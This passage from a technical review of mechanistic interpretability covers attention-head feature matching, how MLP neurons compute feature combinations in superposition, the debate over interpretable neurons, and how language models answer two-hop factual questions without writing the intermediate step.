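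The tests in the previous section showed that the circuit accounts for most of the model's score but is incomplete. Some heads take over only when the name movers are disabled. The study also left the MLP layers unexplained, even though the model could not do the task when every MLP layer except the first was disabled. In the larger GPT-2 medium, a small set of heads again affected the output directly, but not all of them attended to the two names.

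### Why a head attends where it does

Path patching can show that S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries without showing which features in the queries and keys match. Attribution graphs, the subject of a later section, originally left this out too, because they treat attention weights as fixed. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled the gap by writing the stream at each position as a weighted sum of features from a sparse autoencoder. A head's score then splits into one term for every pair of features:

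score = sum over pairs of (strength of query feature *f*) × (strength of key feature *g*) × *f*ᵀ(*Q*ᵀ*K*)*g* + bias and error terms

The largest terms explain why the score is high. If each position had 50 active features, there would be 2,500 pairs, so the method is most useful when a few pairs contribute most of the score.

Researchers studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". One group of heads copies information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", which then carries a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" partly because it is a name and partly because of that feature. When the researchers removed the feature from these heads' keys, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. This is the two-step mechanism described in 2021, except that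 the heads match a kind of name as well as a particular token.

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found even looser matching in the same model. In a poem with a line ending in "dream", one head attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The main query feature represented an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the main key feature represented a line break after an "ee" sound. All of the flexibility was in the QK circuit, while the OV circuit copied the line break as an ordinary induction head would.

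Feature pairs can also show that a model skips an expected intermediate step. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to retrieve the banana's colour and then compare it with the stated one, but found no clear evidence of this. In what they call concordance heads, a yellow feature in the query and a banana feature in the key raise the attention score, while a red feature and a banana feature lower it. Discordance heads do the reverse. Replacing a yellow feature with a red one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads responded to whether "18+5=23" was correct, again with no clear sign that the model had first worked out the sum. The comparison can take place in the attention score itself, so a model can check an answer without producing its own.

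### What single heads do across many texts

An explanation of what a head does on one prompt may not hold on others. Luger and colleagues examined a head that earlier work had linked to measuring line width and found that it also had two unrelated functions. It connected the pieces of long words that the tokenizer had split, and it connected the two tokens of years such as 1776, split into "1" and "776". Feature pairs suggested that it connected the tokens of every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tested each year, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

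Another head gave a clear example of K-composition in a large model. In a text about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the unrelated word "a". An earlier head had copied Zambian features to "a" from the name of a Zambian charity, and the later head used those features in its keys. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. With 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27. The head appears to respond when two places do not belong together, but many of its other examples do not clearly fit this description, and Luger and colleagues consider their account partial.

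Researchers can also look for structure in a head without training an autoencoder. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that pairs queries with keys that share a chosen property and with keys that don't, then subtracts one set of average products from the other. This leaves the part of the query and key spaces that matches that property. In small trained heads, swapping two keys' values in these subspaces moved all the attention from one position to the other. The method could not separate two properties that together needed more dimensions than the head had. Lee and colleagues also found interpretable subspaces in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, including ones for the category of an item in a list. But the researcher has to choose the property in advance, and the model may divide up the information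 differently.

*Singular vectors* break a head's QK matrix into ranked pairs of directions. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) reports that in trained Pythia models, a few of these pairs account for most of a token's advantage in attention. The pattern emerges during training and disappears when the vectors are randomly rotated, which supports the idea that heads match on a small number of features at a time.

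### Replacing attention layers with simpler parts

Other researchers train a more readable substitute for the whole attention layer. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called Lorsa, which learns to reproduce the layer's output with thousands of small heads, each writing in a single direction. For Llama 3.1-8B, it replaces the 32 heads in each layer with about 32,000, of which 128 are active at any token. One small head in the substitute for Pythia-160M performs induction only for the word "you". Its keys respond where the token "you" follows a word such as "thank" or "with".

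About a quarter of Lorsa's small heads do work that several original heads share. He et al. take this as evidence of attention superposition, in which a model spreads one operation over several heads. Luger et al. suspect that it occurs but say they have no confirmed example in a real large model. To confirm it, they want a behaviour that makes sense only when several heads are viewed together. The "you" head would not qualify, because its work is split almost equally between two original heads that both perform recognisable induction.

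Lorsa simplifies what heads copy more than where they attend. Each of its QK circuits still has as many dimensions as an original head's, and in the Llama version 128 small heads share each circuit. Performance fell when He and colleagues reduced the number of dimensions, which may mean that some matching depends on many features at once. According to *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025), the features that matter most for what a head copies are not necessarily those that determine where it attends, so a rule based on one feature at each position can miss part of the mechanism.

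*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a model further so that its own attention becomes sparse. In one example, features for "large" and "opposite" at one position explained why a later position attended to it. Such explanations apply to the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

Public tools now include substitutes for attention layers. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, can generate graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include Lorsa heads and list the feature pairs behind their attention. Still, Luger and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the field had no attention equivalent of the transcoder, which breaks an MLP layer into simple features. Early attempts by He and colleagues to find Lorsa heads linked by Q- or K-composition, the kind of link an induction head depends on, had also failed.

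## How MLP layers turn existing features into new ones

Attention heads mostly move information from one position to another. A model must also combine features that are already at the same position, which it does mainly in its MLP layers. It needs this step to get from "Eiffel Tower" to France, or to get the euro from France and a request for a currency.

### What one neuron does

In its original form, an MLP layer takes the stream *h* at one position and computes

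MLP output = *W*ₒᵤₜ ReLU(*W*ᵢₙ*h* + *b*)

Each neuron has one row of *W*ᵢₙ, here called *rᵢ*, one bias *bᵢ* and one column of *W*ₒᵤₜ, here called *wᵢ*. Written neuron by neuron, the same calculation is

activation *nᵢ* = ReLU(*rᵢ* · *h* + *bᵢ*)

MLP output = the sum over *i* of *nᵢwᵢ*

A neuron's row of input weights and its bias determine when it fires, and its column of output weights is the vector it then adds to the residual stream. The activation scales that vector but doesn't change its direction, whatever made the neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". Steering vectors are directions that researchers add to the stream to change a model's behaviour. In the paper's tests, the neurons' own vectors changed behaviour about as well as trained steering methods.

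Most current models use a gated form, in which each neuron reads the stream in two ways and multiplies the results:

*nᵢ* = SiLU(*gᵢ* · *h*) × (*uᵢ* · *h*)

SiLU(*x*) = *x* / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ) is a smooth version of ReLU. It is close to 0 when *x* is very negative and close to *x* when *x* is large. The first factor, the gate, mostly controls whether the neuron fires. The second factor can be positive or negative, so a gated neuron can add or subtract its vector.

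### An AND of two features

Suppose the stream contains two features, France and a request for a currency. Their values *x₁* and *x₂* are 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, and their directions *f₁* and *f₂* have length 1 and are at right angles. A ReLU neuron with the row *f₁* + *f₂* and a bias of −1 then computes

ReLU(*x₁* + *x₂* − 1)

An MLP neuron can output 1 if two features are both present and 0 otherwise. If the neuron's column in the output weight matrix points in the direction of a third feature, such as one for the euro, the layer has computed that feature from the first two. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) starts from this kind of neuron.

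A weighted sum cannot compute this AND, because if neither feature has any effect alone, the two together have none either. The AND therefore differs from the additive route to "euro", where each cue raises the logit by itself.

A gated neuron can compute the same AND by multiplying. If its gate detects France and its second factor detects the currency request, its activation is SiLU(*x₁*) × *x₂*, which is about 0.73 when both are present (*x₁* = *x₂* = 1) and 0 otherwise. A longer output weight column can scale the 0.73 back up to 1.

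### The error that overlapping directions add

Suppose the model stores its features in superposition, and every pair of directions has a dot product of 0.1 instead of 0. France alone gives the neuron an input of 1.1, because the France direction also overlaps with *f₂*. Each unrelated feature in the stream adds another 0.2, with 0.1 coming from its overlap with *f₁* and 0.1 from its overlap with *f₂*.

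| Features present | Correct output | Right angles, bias −1 | Overlap 0.1, bias −1 | Overlap 0.1, bias −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| France and currency request | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| France and two unrelated features | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| France and four unrelated features | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

When four unrelated features are present, the neuron promotes "euro" almost as strongly as it should for a question about French money. A more negative bias removes the smaller errors but also weakens the correct signal. The neuron therefore works only if few features are present at once, which is what sparsity means in the theory below.

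The overlaps in the table are large and all have the same sign. By contrast, two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/64, positive or negative, so many of the errors cancel. With random directions, fifty unrelated features would typically shift the neuron's input by about 0.16.

One neuron can also correct an error that another introduces. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment in which a small network learned to output the absolute value of each of its sparse inputs. Computing each value separately would take two ReLU neurons per input, but the network shared neurons among inputs. When one input wrongly raised another's output, a second neuron lowered that output, and a final ReLU set any negative result to zero.

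### How many functions a layer can compute

Giving each pair of 1,000 features its own AND neuron would take 499,500 neurons. Hänni and colleagues showed that far fewer neurons are enough if the number of features present at once stays below a fixed limit. Their construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so the neuron fires when at least two of its features are present. A later step reads the AND of France and the currency request by averaging the neurons that connect to both.

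Suppose there are 10,000 neurons, and each has a 10% chance of connecting to any given feature. About 100 of them connect to both France and the currency request. If France is present with one unrelated feature, about 10 of those 100 also connect to the unrelated feature and fire even though the currency request is absent. The average across the 100 neurons is then 0.1 when it should be 0. With more neurons, the connection probability can be lower, which reduces the error.

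For *m* features that each have their own input dimension, the number of neurons needed grows only as the eighth power of log *m*. If the inputs are in superposition, it grows roughly as √*m*. These results describe growth as *m* becomes very large and don't give practical sizes. Shi and colleagues note that for a million features, the eighth power of the logarithm is about 25 billion. To keep errors from building up from layer to layer, Hänni and colleagues add layers that reduce the errors. This doubles the depth and raises the width to about *m*^(2/3) multiplied by the square of the number of features present. The result then holds for all but a negligible fraction of inputs.

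Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a limit in the other direction. They consider an architecture that must be able to compute any chosen list of *k* ANDs, depending on how its weights are set. The same *k* ANDs can appear in *k*! different orders, so the weights must hold enough information to tell these apart, which is roughly *k* log₂ *k* bits. A layer with *n* neurons and *n* inputs has *n*² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, then

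*n*² must be at least proportional to *k* log *k*

and *n* neurons can compute at most about *n*²/log *n* features. For 10,000 neurons that is roughly 7.5 million, ignoring constant factors. Storing features is far cheaper, because the number of sparse features that *n* dimensions can represent grows exponentially with *n*.

Adler and Shavit also give a construction that nearly reaches this limit, using about √*k* × log *k* neurons. Its outputs are exact, so errors don't build up when later layers use them. But it relies heavily on sparsity, because allowing *v* features to be present at once multiplies the required network size by about *v*2ᵛ log *m*, and *v*2ᵛ rises from 8 for two features to 10,240 for ten.

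Adler and Shavit's limit applies to an architecture that must handle a whole family of tasks, so it doesn't cap what one specialised layer can do. The all-pairs construction can therefore compute about *m*²/2 ANDs with roughly √*m* neurons without contradicting it. Shi and colleagues explain that the tasks differ, since a layer that always computes every pair in a fixed arrangement doesn't need weights that specify which ANDs to compute. The construction also leaves the averaging to a later step, which, as *Compressed Computation* (2025) points out, makes the model effectively two layers deep.

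Training does not necessarily find such solutions. According to Adler and Shavit, later work found one of their techniques in small trained networks. *Compressed Computation* reports that a model trained on the all-pairs task learned dense circuits, whereas the theoretical construction uses sparse connections.

Shi and colleagues also describe a network whose low loss misleadingly suggested computation in superposition. The network had 50 neurons and had to apply ReLU to each of 100 inputs. Its loss was lower than if it had handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest, but this advantage disappeared when researchers corrected the task, which had accidentally mixed the inputs together. On the corrected task, training with squared error produced a network that handled half the inputs and dropped the others. The network shared neurons among inputs only when the loss penalised large errors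 more heavily. With a fourth-power loss, each input used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs.

Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough MLP layer makes every pairwise AND of its input features readable, even with random weights. Finding "France and a currency request" in a layer's activations with a probe is therefore weak evidence that training produced a detector for that combination, or that any later layer uses it.

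### Interference weights in a small trained model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Anthropic researchers Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured the effects of overlap in a one-layer transformer they had trained, with 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional stream. They replaced its 1,024 neurons with the 4,096 features of a transcoder, a trained substitute for an MLP layer that a later section describes. They then multiplied the model's matrices together to get one "virtual weight" for each direct connection among tokens, positions, features and output logits.

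There were about 331 million of these connections, more than 100 times the number of parameters. They all pass through the same 256 dimensions, so training cannot set them independently, and strengthening a useful one can create useless ones. Turner and colleagues define interference weights as connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

For example, in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model must predict "E" after "IN". The output token with the largest direct weight from "IN" is "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The top-scoring tokens on the model's three paths are almost as odd: "Mrs" on the direct path from the current token, "ely" on the attention path and "ATION" on the MLP path. "E" is the only continuation that all three paths score fairly highly, so its total is high when the model adds the scores.

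Turner and colleagues measured a weight's effectiveness (how much it changes the output probabilities) and its helpfulness (how much the loss rises when they remove it). The "utions" weight was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", and its small effect was harmful. Removing the least effective 70% of all virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. For comparison, the model's training loss ended at about 3.33 nats. The great majority of the most effective weights were helpful.

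Removing interference did not make the model easy to understand. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, which suggests tens of millions of useful connections remain. Turner and colleagues suspect a different choice of features would give a sparser description. They also caution that their measures require too much computation to apply throughout a large model.

One of the transcoder's features works much like the AND above. It fires on line breaks inside repetitive blocks of code. Attention brings in evidence that the text is code, both at line breaks and at other whitespace, but the other whitespace tokens have strongly negative weights into the feature, so this evidence isn't enough to make it fire there. The feature's largest positive weights come from token positions, but a second path from the same positions almost cancels their variation, so someone reading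 the raw weights from largest to smallest would start with the wrong explanation.

### The dispute over readable neurons

Researchers moved to transcoders and similar tools because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things, and superposition was the leading explanation.

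In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026), of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that this conclusion was wrong. The paper counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as two separate poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. On this account, many apparent mixtures are extensions of a single job. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and later "do it yourself". Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations an auditor includes and what counts as one job. The figure describes how coherent a neuron's role looks, and does not by itself show how neurons combine to produce an answer.

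In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

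The result shows that weak activations in these experts contribute little to the average prediction. The set of 320 neurons changes from token to token, so the model still needs far more than 320 overall. Sparse firing also doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning. In the random construction above, with 1,000 features and a 10% chance of each connection, only about 8% of the neurons fire when five features are present. Yet each neuron connects to about 100 features and so responds to nearly 5,000 different pairs. A layer computing in superposition could therefore pass the same test.

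In other tests that bear more directly on meaning, Tigges and colleagues grouped each neuron's firings into modes, according to which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. The researchers also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using only the description, a second model could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, although random text is an easy comparison. Activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating a neuron. This is causal evidence that the descriptions capture much of what strong activations do, though Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

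Shone and Dunlap (2026) study what neurons add to the residual stream. In Part 1, they describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on another about who wrote the Gospel of John. The neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases, so it works like an OR, with two unrelated triggers for one output, even though it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

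This figure describes a neuron's output and gives little information about what makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap read the outputs with the J-lens, which describes activations in terms of words the model might say. The J-lens could miss a signal that later layers use but that has no clear link to any word. Shone and Dunlap also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact. Each neuron can therefore be readable even though the computation is spread over many of them.

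The number of neurons a model needs also depends on its size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the silencing test to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and measured how many neurons each model had to keep to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token rose. It also rose in the other three families of dense models, which have no separate experts.

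| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

A complete account of one prediction by the largest Gemma model could therefore involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each were easy to describe. The counts don't show that the neurons are hard to describe, and inneratom-ai haven't yet tested Cammarata's 90% figure. The counts also include all the neurons that keep the whole probability distribution nearly intact. Explaining one choice, such as "euro" over "pound", may take far fewer. A later section covers the small neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found.

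Goodfire's choice of model may also have made its figure look better. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. According to inneratom-ai, including that expert raises the share of active neurons their rule keeps from 7.8% to about 18%, although 12% would be enough if all the neurons were ranked together. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that neurons in experts are consistently less polysemantic than those in dense models. The router may be part of the reason, since an expert's neurons process only the tokens sent to them. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method. They have not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

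Even if every neuron turned out to be interpretable, superposition could remain in the residual stream, because far more neurons write to it than it has dimensions. A later neuron that reads one neuron's output will also pick up traces of others. The interference weights in the one-layer model arise in the same way. Conversely, Shi and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, because rotating a set of orthogonal features is enough to spread each one over many neurons.

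The texts used for testing matter too. testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire. Average loss is also a poor guide to rare kinds of processing. If one prediction in a thousand depended on an unwritten intermediate result such as France, an extra 5 nats of loss on each would raise the average by only 0.005 nats.

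## How models answer two-step factual questions without writing the middle step

Ordinary text seldom forces a model to work out an intermediate result without writing it down, so researchers construct questions that do. They usually chain two facts together. Each fact is a relation *r* that leads from one entity to another, and each step along the chain is a hop. A two-hop question names a starting entity *e₀* and two relations, and the answer is *e₂*:

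*e₁* = *r₀*(*e₀*)

*e₂* = *r₁*(*e₁*)

In the Eiffel Tower prompt, *e₀* is the tower, *r₀* maps a landmark to its country, *e₁* is France, *r₁* maps a country to its currency, and *e₂* is the euro. A question with *k* hops has *k* − 1 bridge entities between the start and the answer.

The equations define the correct answer, but a model can also reach it by the memorised or additive routes described earlier, without computing *e₁*.

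### France first, then the euro

On the sequential account, early layers find the country at the position of "Tower", attention carries the result to the end of the prompt, and later layers at that position retrieve the currency. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues tested this account in *Hopping Too Late* (2024) on six Llama and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. They built 82,020 questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the starting entity is the song, the bridge (the unwritten middle step) is John Lennon, and the answer is Yoko Ono.

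The researchers used Patchscopes, which has a model describe one of its own activations in words, to find the first layer at which the description named each entity. The table gives the average first layer for each entity, across questions the models answered correctly.

| Model | Layers | Bridge, at the subject | Bridge, at the last position | Answer, at the last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
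| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

In every model, the bridge became readable at the subject before the answer became readable at the last position of the prompt, as the sequential account predicts. But in three of the Llama models, the answer on average became readable at the last position before the bridge did, which fits that account less well. These averages cover different sets of questions, though, because Patchscopes found the answer at the last position in 71–86% of cases and the bridge there in only 34–75%. A model may also pass along some of its information about Lennon without passing anything that a readout would decode as his name.

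To check that information moves between the two positions, Biran and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to the subject in seven neighbouring layers at a time. In 78–97% of correctly answered questions, this changed the answer, the bridge was detectable at the last position with one of two readouts, or both. These signs appeared mostly in the middle layers.

Blocking attention shows that the last position causally depends on information from the subject, but not that the model uses the bridge. A model that had memorised a direct link between "Imagine" and Yoko Ono would also fail if attention to "Imagine" were blocked. To test whether the model uses the bridge, researchers have to swap out the bridge alone. Later sections describe such swaps in Claude models, and an attribution graph for a question that leads from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

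### Running out of layers

Models can often recall both facts in a chain separately but still fail to combine them. Under the sequential account, the limit on depth described earlier could explain this. If information about France reaches the last position only after the layers that can look up a country's currency, the second look-up fails, no matter how many layers remain. The same model could still complete "The currency of France is", because the country is in the prompt from the start.

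Biran and colleagues compared questions that models answered correctly with questions they got wrong despite knowing both facts. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge became readable at layer 8.9 on average in the successes and layer 11.9 in the failures. The pattern was weaker across all six models. The bridge appeared later in the failures in four of them, though by only 0.2 layers in Llama 2 7B, and slightly earlier in the failures in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B.

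They then tried to repair the failures with a method they call back-patching:

1. Run the prompt and save the residual stream at one position in a later layer.
2. Run the same prompt again and insert the saved vector at the same position in an earlier layer.
3. Let the model continue from there and generate its answer.

The layers in between then run a second time, on a state that already contains their results. If the model had identified Lennon too late, the second pass would let it use the information about Lennon's marriage stored in the lower layers. Back-patching at the subject corrected between 32% of failures (Llama 2 13B) and 66% (Pythia 6.9B). At the last position, it corrected between 36% and 62%.

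These figures come from a lenient test, which counts a failure as repaired if any pair of layers gives the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, and choosing the successful one requires knowing the answer. With so many attempts, disturbing the model may sometimes produce the right name by chance. Counting how often back-patching produces a particular wrong answer, such as the spouse of another musician, would help measure this. Biran and colleagues don't offer back-patching as a practical way to answer questions.

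The pattern of successes supports the account better than the total number does. At the last position in Llama 2 13B, back-patching worked best from upper layers into lower ones, where a second pass should help if the account is correct. All four Llama models also gained more from back-patching at the last position than at the subject, so the second look-up may fail more often than the first.

### Questions with a shortcut

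Articles about the song "Imagine" often mention Yoko Ono, so a model could connect the two without identifying Lennon. It could also guess an answer that is common for the type of question, such as the United States when the question asks for a country. Because of these shortcuts, a correct answer doesn't by itself show that the model worked out the middle step. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes the earlier evidence as mixed and notes that models often failed two-hop questions even when they could answer both one-hop questions.

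Biran and colleagues removed a question such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" if the model gave the same answer to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". This left at least 70,000 questions for each model. The filter catches shortcuts strong enough to work on an incomplete question, but a weaker association could still help when all the cues are present, as in the additive route to "euro" described earlier.

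In November 2024, researchers released a stricter test set, SOCRATES, which deals with the source of the shortcut. They excluded questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in training text, and questions that models could guess or answer from only part of the wording. They then measured latent composability:

latent composability = two-hop questions answered correctly / two-hop questions for which the model knows both facts

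The best models reached about 80% when the middle answer was a country and only about 5% when it was a year. One of the year questions asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model must recall that she was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the Games that year.

The gap can't be due to missing knowledge, since the measure includes only questions for which the model knows both facts. Models may retrieve a country whenever they process a name, but retrieve a birth year only when the text clearly calls for one. The researchers could read out the bridge more often in the types of question that models answered well, which fits this explanation. An average over all two-hop questions therefore depends heavily on how many of them have a country as the middle step.

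Another way to exclude shortcuts is to teach a model invented facts that no earlier text could have linked. In an earlier version of *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) found that models could combine such facts if they had appeared together in training or in the prompt. The next section covers such training experiments.

### Answers that become readable before the bridge

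If a model always worked through the hops in order, each bridge would become available before the entities that depend on it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction on longer chains in *Layer-Order Inversion*. They ran GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE, a set of questions with two to four hops and labelled intermediate facts. Like Biran and colleagues, they recorded the first layer at which they could identify each entity using Patchscopes. The averages below are for questions where the model answered the full question and every single-hop question correctly.

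| Model | Hops | First bridge, at the subject | Last bridge, at the subject | Answer, at the last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 4.35 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 3.60 | 5.24 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 5.37 | 8.18 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.61 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.08 | 7.41 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.61 | 4.06 | 4.24 |

In both Llama 3 and GPT-J, the single bridge in two-hop questions became readable well before the answer. On four-hop questions in Llama 3, however, the answer became readable at layer 4.24, before the first bridge at layer 5.61. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. On three-hop questions in Llama 3, the answer became readable after the first bridge but nearly three layers before the second. GPT-J showed much less evidence of this inversion. Its three-hop answers became readable only 0.19 layers before the second bridge, and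 its four-hop answers became readable after every bridge.

On average, the answer to a two-hop question does not become readable before the bridge, but in some individual questions it does. Liu and colleagues checked individual questions in Llama 3 where both the first bridge and the answer were readable. The answer became readable first in 37% of two-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 70% of four-hop questions.

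Readings from such early layers are noisy. Liu and colleagues caution that Patchscopes can produce near-random text there, and that common names, such as those of countries and cities, can match the right entity by chance. Their setup also makes chance matches more likely because it inserts each saved state at every layer of the second prompt and samples three texts each time. A 32-layer model therefore yields 96 texts per state, only one of which has to match. When Liu and colleagues discarded the 90% of texts least similar to the question, the inversion on four-hop questions in Llama 3 remained, but the gap shrank from 1.37 layers to 0.17. Applying the same cut to each question separately left a gap of 0.78 layers.

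Another reason for caution is that, on the same four-hop questions, Patchscopes first decoded the starting entity at the entity's own position at layer 4.37 on average, slightly later than it decoded the answer at the end of the prompt. If these averages describe typical questions, the answer was readable before the model had clearly identified the starting entity. Such an early reading may be a guess from the other words in the question, or a chance match. A useful control would be to count how often an equally common wrong answer appears at the same layers.

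### Recall first, selection later

Liu and colleagues explain the inversion with a "probabilistic recall-and-extract framework." In the shallow layers, MLPs recall many facts that might be relevant. Some of this recall is "vertical," building up from layer to layer at the subject, where "Eiffel Tower" might call up Paris, France and the euro. "Horizontal" recall works across token positions, as the growing context makes some answers likely even if the model hasn't found every bridge. Attention in the deeper layers then extracts the information that fits the question.

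Word order helps explain how a later fact could appear at the subject's position. In "The currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands is", the model has already processed "currency" and "country" when it reaches "Tower", so it can begin both look-ups there. Using Patchscopes, Liu and colleagues could often read every entity in the chain at the subject's position.

They describe the final prediction as a mixture of routes. For a two-hop question, it is roughly

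P(*e₂*) ≈ P(hop route) × P(*e₁* given *e₀*, *r₀*) × P(*e₂* given *e₁*, *r₁*) + P(direct route) × P(*e₂* given the direct route) + other routes

The hop route's contribution is multiplied by a success probability for each hop, so it shrinks as chains get longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hop route has a weight of 0.7 and each hop succeeds with probability 0.7, while the direct route has a weight of 0.3 and succeeds half the time. The direct route then adds 0.15 to the probability of a correct answer, however many hops there are. The hop route adds 0.7 × 0.7² = 0.34 for two hops and 0.7 × 0.7⁴ = 0.17 for four. Ignoring the other routes, the direct route's share of that probability rises from 30% to 47%. Its share would also be larger in a weaker model, whose single hops fail more often. Nobody has measured these weights inside a model, so the equation illustrates the framework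 but doesn't test it.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the early readings matter by adding noise to the subject's embedding, the vector that enters the first layer, and saving the resulting activations. They inserted these one at a time into a normal run and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, changing early-layer activations at the last few tokens had a larger effect than changing those at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, the last tokens mattered much less than the subject.

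This result weakens the evidence that models use an answer that is readable in early layers. Inversion was clearest in Llama 3, but that model depended little on the shallow layers at the end of the prompt. GPT-J depended on them more and had almost no inversion on average. The intervention also replaces everything the noise has changed at a position, so even in GPT-J it doesn't show that the model used an early copy of the answer.

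Decoding the answer early counts against the strict claim that it can appear only after every bridge. An answer that is present before France must have come from another source, unless France was already there in a form that the readout missed. That is a real possibility, since Patchscopes failed to find the bridge at the subject in 25–54% of the questions that Biran and colleagues' models answered correctly.

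But a model can have an early guess and still rely on the bridge for its final answer. Suppose "euro" is faintly readable at layer 4, and the look-up from France adds most of its score at layer 20. Patchscopes would record the answer at layer 4, although the later step determined it. An early guess at the last position also can't affect how the model finds France at "Tower", because attention only carries information from earlier positions to later ones. To test whether the model uses the bridge, a researcher could replace France with Japan at the subject and keep the early state at the last position unchanged. If the answer became "yen", the model would be using the bridge, even though "euro" was readable earlier.

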